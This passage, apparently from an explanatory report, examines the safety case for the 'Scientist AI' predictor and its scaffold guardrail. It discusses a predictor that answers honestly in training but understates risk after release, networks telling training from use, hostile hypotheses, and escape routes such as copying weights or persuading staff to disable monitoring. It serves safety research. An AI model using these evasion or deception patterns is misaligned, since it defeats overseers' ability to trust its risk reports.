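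For questions with two outcomes, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the rule makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. The rule also scores some accurate forecasts higher than others. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, but either 10% or 90% would score best. No proper scoring rule can offer the same guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes.

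Changing the question helps more. If the forecast affects the bank only through what depositors do, a developer can ask for the chance that the bank fails if depositors run and the chance that it fails if they don't. Boeken and colleagues show that an accurate answer always exists when the condition covers every way the forecast affects the event. If the forecast also affected whether other banks would lend to this one, the question would have to specify whether they lend.

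Conditional questions create another problem, which matters for oversight because people act on some answers and never test the others. Suppose a company has two ways to repair a server. One works 50% of the time and the other 25%, and the company uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the predictor forecasts honestly, the company uses the better method, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for the better method, the company uses the worse one, and the predictor's expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers that the 20% forecast was false, because nobody tries that method. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, and they prove that ordinary scoring rules can't avoid the problem in general.

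They offer two fixes. One rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast. This removes the conflict between them, but it gives the forecaster a stake in outcomes, which LawZero wants to avoid. The other subtracts the part of the loss that comes from unavoidable uncertainty. Both 10% and 99% then get an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing a run. However, their method of estimating that part needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions, which are hard to get for a single bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

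### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

*Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs that limit an answer's influence instead of changing the scoring rule.

Developers score a **counterfactual oracle** only on answers that nobody reads. A random device occasionally seals an answer before anyone sees it, and developers later compare that answer with what happened. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if its answer stayed sealed. If the bank would fail with probability 10% without any forecast, the best answer is 10%. Causing a run wouldn't improve the oracle's score, because depositors don't see the answers that are scored.

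The drawback is that most answers provide no training data. If the device seals 1% of them, developers must ask 10,000 questions to get about 100 scores, and the people who asked those 100 questions get no answer. The answers that people do read predict what would happen if nobody read them. The Covid-19 forecast would then be a useful warning of what will happen if the government does nothing, but a poor guide to what will actually happen.

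A **low-bandwidth oracle** can only choose from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. Developers can then score it even when people read the answer. A choice among 16 answers carries only 4 bits of information, far too little for a persuasive argument. But people must already know the possible answers, which rules out most open-ended questions.

Choosing answers from a short list limits what a predictor can convey, but even one bit of information can change the event. If the list for the bank consists of "10%" and "99%", an answer of "99%" is enough to start the run. People would have to check beforehand that every answer on the list was safe to release, and for that they would need to know how depositors would react.

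### Treating an answer as an intervention

The Scientist AI borrows from the counterfactual oracle but asks about many possible releases instead of only the case where nobody reads the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training question roughly as "What would be the probability of this event if you were to answer q?", for different values of q. For the bank, an accurate predictor would give these results:

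| Released answer q | Probability of failure if q goes out | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No |
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 50% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

In slightly simplified notation, the condition that Bengio and colleagues set for a self-consistent answer is

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where y is the bank's failure and x is the context. The "do" marks an intervention: the question supposes that someone sets the released answer to q, whatever the predictor would otherwise have answered. Without it, a release of 99% from a reliable predictor would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. An intervention changes only the predictor's estimates of what comes afterwards, never its estimates of the past.

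The scaffold, which is ordinary code, then chooses which answer to release, using criteria that people can audit. It could choose the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that answer is 10%. If no answer is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the closest one. In the Covid-19 example, that would be about 50%, which would be wrong by 50 points whatever happened. It would be better to withhold the answer or give a conditional one.

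Fornasiere and colleagues mention another possible criterion, which ignores consequences and picks the least certain prediction. For this bank it also selects 10%, because 99% is closer to certainty. But if the bank had a 1% chance of failing when depositors were calm and an 80% chance when they panicked, the same criterion would select 80% and start a run, so a criterion that ignores consequences can still cause harm. The design's advantage is that people can see the criterion and debate it, which they couldn't do if the choice were hidden in the network's weights.

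During training, no signal may pass back through the released answer into the predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe one arrangement that would meet their informal version of this rule. It splits the training loss into a part for explaining past records and a part for predicting future consequences. In the second part, the software treats the predictor's beliefs about the past as fixed numbers, a technique called a stop-gradient. An error about the future can then change how the predictor gets from its beliefs to a forecast, but not the beliefs themselves.

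All of this requires accurate answers to "what if" questions, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Records only cover the forecasts people published, so they don't show what would have followed other forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on interventional questions built from small pieces of causal models, and on toy situations in which a released prediction changes the outcome. It is uncertain whether a predictor could apply what it learned there to something like a bank. If it predicted that depositors would panic at 30% when they would really panic at 8%, the scaffold would release 10% as the safe answer and cause the run.

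### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Informally, it means that training should have the same result whichever outcomes someone might prefer. The formal definition is a symmetry condition: swapping two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior should not affect training.

If someone is going to toss a fair coin next year, swapping heads and tails in every possible future changes neither the past nor any prior probability. An objective that rewards heads isn't invariant under this swap, because it gives different losses to a predictor whose answers lead people to bring about heads and to its mirror image, whose answers lead them to bring about tails.

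In general, a permitted relabelling σ matches each possible world with another, one to one. It must leave the past unchanged, and every event must have the same prior probability as the event it turns into. The definition then covers three things:

- A predictor is invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every question it can answer in both forms.
- An objective J is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabelled one.
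- A training process is invariant if it is exactly as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not every predictor produced during training, because a randomly initialised network will make lopsided errors. The exact posterior is invariant because it depends only on the prior, which σ preserves, and on the dataset, which belongs to the past. A predictor that answers 50% to every question is also invariant, so invariance is not evidence of accuracy.

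### Steering a random walk

An example in the 2026 paper shows what the symmetry rules out. A marker sits on a whole number z and repeatedly moves one step left or right. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast of that step, but is kept between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent.

A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to +5. It would forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was left of +5, and a 25% chance whenever it was right of +5. Each forecast would be perfectly accurate, so no calibration test would reveal the steering.

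Now swap left and right throughout the future. The prior in the example treats the two directions alike, so this is a permitted relabelling. It turns position z into −z, which means that an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Steering to +5 violates this equation. The predictor would have to answer 75% at +3, but the equation then requires 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. An invariant predictor could pull the marker towards +5 on the positive side only if it pulled equally hard towards −5 on the negative side.

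Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry does not protect against steering towards zero. The mirror maps zero to itself, so a predictor could answer 75% to the left of zero, 50% at zero and 25% to the right, and still satisfy the equation everywhere. With these forecasts, the marker would spend about 93% of its time within two steps of zero, whereas with a constant forecast of 50% it would typically end up about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 moves. In a real application, the unprotected target might be a status quo that the prior treats as the midpoint, such as an unchanged share price.

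More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where it starts. Every position is now equivalent under the prior, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

### What the symmetry leaves out

Few real events are as symmetrical as positions on a ring, and which symmetries count depends on the prior. If the prior gave heads 51%, swapping heads and tails would no longer be a permitted relabelling. The mirror argument for the random walk also assumes that the prior gives every possible set of released forecasts the same probability. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the released forecasts steering the marker to +5, the posterior would too, and it would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues accept that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the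 prior in this way.

The symmetry may contribute little in practice, as the bank example shows. The permitted relabellings include swaps between self-consistent answers only if the prior gives those answers equal probability, and there is no reason to expect this for 10% and 99%. The main protection against announcing the collapse therefore comes from keeping real outcomes out of the training signal and letting the scaffold choose the answer.

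The definition also does not cover a future event that the past already fixes, because no permitted relabelling can move it. It does cover attempts to influence such an event through a released answer, since the answer lies in the future. Protection also depends on whether the predictor's limited question language can express the relabelled event, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but do not analyse.

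A finished predictor would be hard to test for invariance, because demonstrating a violation would require finding a relabelling that preserves the prior over the entire world and also moves the event. Bengio and colleagues concede that the property is hard to certify from behaviour, and hope to construct an objective that has it by definition. They have not yet worked out whether the stop-gradient arrangement would qualify. For now, the definition is more useful to designers as a specification than to auditors as a test. Even training that met the definition could produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and bounding the probability of that requires a separate argument.

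### Retraining and choosing between versions

When a predictor is trained on a fixed dataset, the effects of its later predictions can't influence that training. But developers will want to retrain on newer data and compare versions to decide which to keep, and both could let the effects of earlier predictions influence which predictor they end up with.

Bengio and colleagues allow retraining, but events after a predictor's release must not influence the training run that produced it. Those events may enter a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary contextualized records. If a predictor published a 99% probability on Monday that the bank would fail, and the bank failed on Thursday, the new dataset would contain both facts. The next predictor would have to explain them, and the training objective would not reward the earlier forecast for coming true.

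Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis of repeated retraining partly supports this rule. When each round fits the outcomes of the previous round and treats them as fixed, the forecasts can settle on a self-consistent answer without any pressure towards the most predictable one. But which answer they settle on depends on the starting forecast. Suppose a developer retrains a simple forecaster on many banks like the one in the example. If it starts at 5%, about 10% of the banks fail, and retraining moves it to 10%, where it stays. If it starts at 50%, about 99% fail, and retraining moves it to 99%. The collapse still harms depositors, even though nothing in training favoured it.

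The Scientist AI's records could help it avoid this trap, because they would show that the failures followed high forecasts. But the records would cover only released forecasts, so if the predictor had always released 10%, they would contain no direct evidence of what happens after a forecast above 30%.

Choosing between versions by their accuracy after deployment is riskier. Suppose a developer tries two versions on 100 such banks each. Version A publishes a 10% chance of failure every time, and about 10 banks fail. Version B publishes 99%, and about 99 fail. B has the better average log loss, 0.06 against 0.33, so a developer who chose by record would keep B, which caused about 89 more failures. This would happen even if both versions were trained on fixed data. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between versions by their errors after deployment, and allow only measures that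 depend on the fixed dataset.

This rule stops developers from judging an overseer by its record in use, which is the most natural test. They could partly replace that test by having new versions forecast future events and keeping the forecasts sealed, as with the counterfactual oracle. Sealed forecasts can't influence events, so choosing a version by their accuracy wouldn't reward influence, but the rule as written excludes this too. The rule also binds only developers. Companies shopping for a predictor will compare track records, and a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true will have a very good one. If sales determine which predictors stay in use, they will reintroduce the feedback that developers kept out of training.

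## Whether training could still produce a predictor with goals

Keeping the consequences of a predictor's answers out of training removes the reward for influencing events. But the network could still acquire a goal as a by-product of learning to predict.

Suppose the network that predicts data loss comes to contain a process that favours keeping AI agents running. During training, this process reports accurate probabilities, because the training software would change it if it didn't. After release, it reports only a 0.5% risk of data loss for the few dangerous commands that would serve its goal. It still answers honestly about everything else, so its training loss and its calibration on ordinary commands don't reveal the problem.

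### A goal-directed process inside the network

Training searches for network weights that give a low loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that this search may find a network that carries out its own search, with a different aim. Bengio and colleagues call the process inside such a network an "inner optimizer". The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected for genes that spread but produced people who make their own plans, which can include having no children.

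Planning can help a predictor make forecasts. To forecast a hacker's next step, for example, it helps to work out which steps would get the hacker into the system. A network that had learned to do this would have the planning ability needed to pursue goals, though not necessarily a goal of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues listed three conditions for an inner optimizer to deceive its developers. It must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, represent that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect that threat to end. The Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory between questions, which Bengio and colleagues say protects against strategies that require memory. This protection is limited because the same weights produce every answer, so a goal stored in them could influence thousands of answers in the same direction without any memory.

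The third condition is easier to meet if the network can tell training from use. In a relevant LawZero experiment, language models could identify which sentence's activations the researchers had disturbed with dropout or random noise, and could learn from labelled examples to tell dropout from noise.

LawZero also reports that Qwen3-32B, without any examples, named the disturbance more accurately as it got stronger. When the researchers gave the model examples with the two labels swapped, its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model already associated each disturbance with the correct name.

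Dropout is a training technique, so a network's own activations could give it a clue about whether it is in training. Making test questions look like real ones or denying the network a memory wouldn't remove this clue. But the models in the experiment only answered questions about the disturbances, and none changed its behaviour because it had detected training. Developers could also remove this clue by applying the same disturbances in training and in use.

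### Predicted agents and hostile hypotheses

A predictor without goals can still produce text that serves the goals of the agents it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues considered a model that only predicts text. If the model calculates that a scheming AI probably wrote the text so far, its most accurate continuation is what that AI would write next. People would then be reading manipulative text from a model that has no goal of manipulating them. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, similarly argues that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character.

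Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one, and that contextualization records what an agent wrote as evidence about that agent. If the company asks whether a command will destroy data, the correct answer doesn't depend on what any character wants people to believe. The reply is good for factual questions, as long as factual syntax keeps its meaning. It doesn't help when someone asks what a manipulative AI would write, because an accurate answer would contain the manipulation.

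In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ELK report, described a stranger possibility involving the universal prior, which treats every program that could have generated the data as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs may describe entire worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. If these beings worked out that someone was using such programs to make predictions, they could make their program's output match the real data for a long time and then depart from it when it suited them. No data from before the departure could distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short programs, so the argument applies to the posterior itself, which is the target of training.

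How much harm such a hypothesis could do depends on its weight. Suppose the honest hypotheses give a command a 40% risk of destroying data, and a hostile one gives it zero. If the hostile hypothesis has weight h, the posterior risk is

(1 − h) × 40%.

With h at 1%, the risk is still 39.6%. To bring it below a limit of 1%, the hostile hypothesis would need more than 97.5% of the posterior weight. Christiano argued that the hypothesis could dominate the posterior in this way, because a program for a world containing such beings might be shorter than a direct description of the data. The argument is speculative, since nobody can list the relevant programs and compare their lengths.

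Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior may contain a model of a malicious agent without itself being a malicious agent. They add that if a hypothesis with such an agent dominated the posterior, people could detect it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The hypothesis would also make the posterior more cautious, since it predicts that the agent will cause harm.

This works when a hacker is already inside the company's servers. It works less well in Christiano's case, where the hostile hypothesis predicts that nothing will go wrong, which hides the harm. The design's requirement that future events follow mechanisms from the past helps a little, because it rules out a hypothesis whose mechanisms are replaced on a certain date. It doesn't rule out one in which the same beings chose the outputs all along.

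### Three premises about dangerous predictors

The main safety argument in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training produces a network that differs from the posterior in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues ask what answers the network would have to give to cause serious harm, and how often training would produce such answers. They don't try to determine whether the network contains an inner optimizer, so the argument covers accidental errors as well as hidden goals, as long as they lead to the same harmful pattern of answers.

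One argument starts from the premise that serious harm requires coordination. Examples include an AI system escaping human oversight, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading staff to turn off monitoring, and a system concentrating money, computing power or political influence in the hands of one actor. A predictor used as a guardrail would check many steps of such a plan. To let the plan through, it would have to underestimate the risk of many of these steps, or make a few extremely large errors, while keeping its answers consistent with each other.

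This premise fits a takeover better than damage to the company's servers, because a single wrong answer can let through a command that deletes the only copy of a folder.

The next premise is that **dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss**. In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to explain why coordinated behaviour is rare. Suppose only 1 in 100 possible moves is good enough at each turn, and a player must make 100 good moves to win. A player who picks moves at random then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposes the logarithm of this probability as a measure of agency, which is about 664 bits in this example.

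Rarity alone is not much protection, since strong Go programs are just as rare among random programs and training still finds them because it rewards winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is meant to find them. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare only predictors with similar loss. They claim that even among networks that predict equally well, very few have the particular errors that would allow serious harm.

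The last premise is that **training does not concentrate on the dangerous predictors**. Training strongly favours a lower loss, but under consequence invariance it does not directly favour a dangerous predictor over a safe one with the same loss. It could do so only indirectly, if danger happened to be linked to something that training does favour.

### The bound and its proof

To state the result, designers first choose a harmful event H and a limit A_safe on how much the system may raise its log-odds over the whole period of use. The comparison is with a system that withholds every answer. If A_safe is 0.7, for example, the system may roughly double the odds of H. A predictor is dangerous if it exceeds the limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues then prove that, at every step of training,

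probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors come from sorting predictors into narrow bands by their training loss:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band.

The table gives an example in which R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100.

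| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest possible share after training | Share of trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0% |
| Medium | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% |
| Low | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |

The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is at most the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, which is 0.0095% here. The proof is that a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, and no entry can exceed C_bad × R_shell, which is 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebraic once the limit on C_bad is granted.

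The result is therefore only as strong as the arguments that the two factors are small. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 10,000, the bound is 1%, which is far too high for a catastrophe. If C_bad is a million, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The theorem allows both values of C_bad, since it requires only that C_bad be finite. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

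The theorem improves on the simpler result about unlimited training because it also covers predictors that training produces on the way to the posterior. But its upper limit is the same at the start of training as at the end, so it doesn't show that further training makes a predictor safer. In its release about the paper, LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim depends on the simpler result and on an informal argument that coordinated deception would make the predictor less accurate.

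### Ten thousand errors or one blind spot

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how small R_shell might be. The predictor checks each of the chatbot's replies, and H is severe psychological harm to a group of initially healthy users. They assume the chatbot would harm these users gradually, over many replies that the predictor wrongly judged to be safe.

Suppose there are 100 users and 100 safety-critical replies to each, so the harm requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

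0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny result comes almost entirely from independence. Suppose instead that 1% of predictors make all 10,000 errors because they fail to recognise slow emotional manipulation, and the others make none. Each error still appears in 1% of predictors, but R_shell is now also 1%, so a C_bad of 100 would be enough to make the bound useless.

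A goal would connect the errors in the same way. The Go example has this problem too. Multiplying the odds over 100 games gives 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but that assumes the games are independent. A program that can win one game against an opponent can usually win many more, because the same skill produces all its good moves.

Errors in existing models often have a common cause. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, for example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. Its training was very different from the Scientist AI's, but both are neural networks that use the same weights for many questions.

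Training should penalise a broad blind spot because it makes many answers wrong, but the penalty may be tiny. Suppose the predictor reports a 2% risk as 0.2% on every question about slow manipulation, and these questions carry one ten-thousandth of the training weight. Under the log score, this adds about 0.000003 to the average loss. Predictors with and without the blind spot could easily fall into the same loss band.

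### Counting the directions of error

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give a more careful argument for rarity that uses geometry instead of independent errors. It represents each predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many directions, each of which is an independent way for its answers to be wrong. In the simplest version, predictors in the same loss band have arrows of equal length pointing in random directions. A predictor is dangerous if enough of its arrow lies along the directions that matter for H.

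If m of the d directions matter, on average m/d of the arrow's squared length lies along them. When d is large, fractions far above this average are extremely rare. Suppose there are a billion directions, 10,000 of them matter, and a predictor is dangerous when the fraction reaches 1%. The average fraction is only 0.001%, and by the formula in the appendix, the share of predictors that are dangerous is below 10 to the power −12 million.

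d could be much smaller than the number of possible questions. A network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are questions it could answer, so its answers can't all vary independently. If its errors varied in only 1,000 directions and 10 of them mattered, the average fraction would be 1%, and about 44% of predictors would be dangerous under the same definition. The argument therefore depends on how many independent ways a trained network can be wrong, which nobody has measured for a Scientist AI.

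Errors may also be more likely in some directions than in others. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. The blind spot about slow manipulation is an example.

Their full estimate combines the geometry with three corrections:

dangerous share in a band ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

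The last term, dΨ, measures how rare the harmful patterns are, where Ψ is the contribution from each direction. N is the number of different error patterns that could lead to H. K₀ measures how much the random starting networks are biased towards those patterns, and K measures how much training could add to that bias. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow with the number of directions that matter for H, which is small, while dΨ grows with the total number of directions. If they are right, dΨ easily outweighs the other terms.

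They also suggest initializing networks so that their answers start near 50%. An error that hides a disaster requires a confidently low answer, so fewer of the initial networks would make such an error, which helps keep K₀ small.

### Whether training might favour dangerous predictors

Even if dangerous predictors are rare among random networks, training might indirectly make them more common. A general ability to plan helps to predict people, companies and other AIs, so it could be an easy way to reach a low loss. Trained predictors would then contain planning processes more often than random networks with the same loss. If those processes also tended to acquire goals, a larger share of trained predictors would be dangerous, even though nobody had rewarded them for it.

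Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links of this kind but expect them to be weak. Training responds to features such as the size of the gradients and the curvature of the loss, none of which indicates whether a predictor is dangerous. This is a reason to expect C_bad to be much smaller than under reinforcement learning, where the reward could directly favour harmful behaviour, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

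The argument also assumes that the networks start from random weights. If a developer started from an existing language model, R_shell would have to describe the variations of that model. If the model already had goals, a large share of its variations could be dangerous before the new training began.

Much of the outside criticism concerns earlier work. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note, examines an earlier theorem by Bengio and colleagues that bounds the probability of harm. The note accepts the mathematics as genuine but objects to the condition that the system's hypotheses must include the true theory of the world. To check this condition, people would have to verify that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the theorem was supposed to help establish.

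The 2026 theorem has a similar problem with C_bad. To confirm that C_bad is small, developers would need to know how common dangerous predictors are after training, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the theorem. The theorem is still useful because it separates a question about the geometry of errors from a question about training, and researchers can look for evidence on each. Bengio and colleagues say that readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely on the simpler result about unlimited training, but that result gives no assurance about any predictor that developers could build.

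In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the mathematical conditions are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary. If one failed, the predictor could still be safe, but this argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.

### Harms outside the argument

Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee covers harm that an AI does "of its own accord" because of goals nobody intended. The 2026 paper leaves out several other ways in which a predictor could contribute to harm:

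- **Honest mistakes.** A predictor may lack the data or computing power to recognise a danger. The argument doesn't cover harm from isolated errors of this kind.
- **Misuse.** Someone may use accurate predictions to plan an attack.
- **Manipulated inputs.** An attacker may choose the training data, or a developer the prior, so that the posterior itself leads to harm. Contextualization gives some protection, since a planted claim enters the data only as a claim, but it doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the contextualizing software. The paper also leaves attacks through the questions themselves to future work.
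- **Several predictors.** The theorem covers one predictor at a time. Two companies might use predictors with the same blind spot, or each predictor's published answers might change the events that the other is predicting.

Agents built on top of the predictor also need a separate safety argument.

A more basic limit is that the theorem uses the posterior to judge which predictors are dangerous. If the posterior gives a new kind of attack almost no chance of succeeding, a predictor that agrees with the posterior counts as safe, even if the attack works every time. Such a predictor also counts as safe if a hostile hypothesis dominates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

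These limits are a reason not to rely on the predictor alone. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. The company in the opening example could keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete, so that a wrong answer from the predictor would do less damage.

### How to look for counterexamples

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their claim. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss, at least one of the two factors would have to be larger than claimed.

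A search that found no dangerous predictors would be much weaker evidence. Showing that fewer than one in a million predictors are dangerous would require testing about 3 million independently trained ones, even with a perfect test. A real test would also miss some dangerous predictors, especially any that behaved well whenever they detected a test.

R_shell is even harder to estimate separately, because it describes random networks that already have a given loss, and random networks almost never predict well. The chance of guessing all the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so researchers can't collect low-loss examples by generating networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common very rare states are. They stress that such experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify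 it on their own.

For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether anything that training responds to can identify the dangerous predictors. Researchers would choose a harmless substitute for danger, such as a particular pattern of underestimated risks. They would then compare predictors with the same loss and test whether gradients, curvature or the state of the training software predicted which ones had the pattern. If so, training might be able to favor those predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that adding controlled noise during training might weaken such a link, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

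Researchers could also use small networks to test whether errors share a cause, which matters most in the chatbot example. They could build a simulated world simple enough to calculate the posterior exactly, train a few thousand predictors on it, and record which risks each one underestimated. Suppose 1% of predictors with similar loss underestimate one risk and 1% underestimate another. If the errors are independent, about 1 predictor in 10,000 should make both. If 1 in 200 makes both, the errors probably share a cause, and multiplying their probabilities would greatly understate the danger.

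## Blocking an agent's action when its predicted harm is too high

Even a very good predictor only outputs probabilities. The ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, has to use them to decide whether to block each action an agent proposes.

Companies already monitor some of their AI systems, but Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, considers these monitors too weak for very powerful agents. He argues that a stronger monitor doesn't need to be an agent, because judging whether an action could hurt people only requires making a prediction.

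### From proposal to decision

For the agent that tidies up the company's servers, the check has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a command, and the scaffold holds it back.
2. The scaffold collects the context, which includes the command, the state of the servers and, if the designers wish, the agent's earlier commands.
3. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm, H, if the command runs.
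4. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the command doesn't run.
5. The scaffold compares the two estimates. It then runs the command, refuses it, or switches to a default that people approved in advance, such as saving a copy of the server and calling an engineer.

The second estimate, the risk without the command, shows how much risk the command adds. Suppose the predictor gives a 4% risk of data loss if the command runs. If the risk without the command is 0.1%, the command accounts for nearly all of the 4%. If a disk on the server is already failing and the risk without the command is 3.9%, the command adds almost nothing. A fixed limit of 1% would still block it, along with every other command on that server that didn't cut the risk below 1%.

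As with released forecasts, the predictor's answers to both questions have to be based on treating the command as an intervention. Suppose engineers mostly restore backups on servers that are already failing. The records might show data loss on 20% of servers after a restore and on 1% of the others, even though restores prevent data loss. A guardrail based only on how often data loss follows a restore would block the restore.

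The context must also be consistent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that a probability is undefined if it is conditional on something impossible, so training can't favour one answer over another. If the context stated as facts that a folder was empty and that it held 300 files, any answer from 0% to 100% would be acceptable. The scaffold can reduce this risk by taking its facts from server logs and recording the agent's description only as a claim.

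### A limit on the rise in log-odds

Bengio and colleagues (2026) give an exact rule for releasing an answer, and a company could apply the same rule to commands if it has a safe default. The rule measures the increase in the log-odds of harm:

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)))

Here c is the context and logit means log-odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that people set beforehand. If releasing the answer would reduce the risk, Δ is zero and the scaffold releases it.

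With α at 1, the scaffold blocks any command that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. A command that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.5% has a Δ of 1.61, so the scaffold blocks it. A command that raises the risk from 20% to 25% has a Δ of 0.29 and passes, although it adds 12.5 times as much probability of harm. The table shows how far a single command can raise the risk before it reaches the threshold.

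| Risk without the command | Risk at which α = 1 blocks it | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |

The rule therefore works well for disasters that are normally very unlikely, where a large relative increase is a useful warning, but poorly for harms that are already likely. The company would expect 50 additional losses from 1,000 commands like the one the rule allowed, compared with 4 from 1,000 like the one it blocked. Also limiting the absolute increase in probability, for example to one percentage point, would block the more damaging command too. The 2026 design allows this because the scaffold may use any explicit safety criteria that people can audit.

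The rule can be too strict for extremely unlikely harms. An increase from one in a billion to three in a billion has a Δ of 1.10. Bengio and colleagues set a small minimum probability, ε, to avoid infinite log-odds, and this also prevents some trivial alarms. With ε at one in a million, both probabilities count as one in a million and Δ is zero. But Δ would also be zero for a command that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million, which might matter greatly if H were the death of millions of people.

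The rule also depends on the estimated risk without the command. Suppose the true risk without it is 0.1%, but the predictor estimates 0.3%. If the command raises the risk to 0.5%, Δ is 0.51 instead of 1.61, and the command passes. Overestimating the risk without the command can thus make the guardrail less strict. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α low enough to allow for estimation errors. They also suggest building a separate estimator of the predictor's error, so that the threshold could be stricter where the predictor is least reliable.

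### The most cautious plausible theory

A single probability can hide disagreement between theories that all fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the true risk when nobody knows which theory is correct. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. If the committee averages its predictions, the others can outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. Always adopting the most pessimistic prediction is also a problem, because in a large enough committee somebody will predict disaster from almost any action. As a compromise, the paper uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

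Suppose three theories could explain the company's records. In theory A, the folders have reliable backups. In theory B, the backups sometimes fail. In theory C, the folders contain the backups.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of data loss | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.77%, which is below the 1% limit, so the scaffold allows the command. But if the scaffold uses the worst prediction from any theory with a posterior of at least 5%, it gets 2% from theory B and blocks the command. The 2026 rule uses the predictor's average, so lowering α is the only way to make it more cautious.

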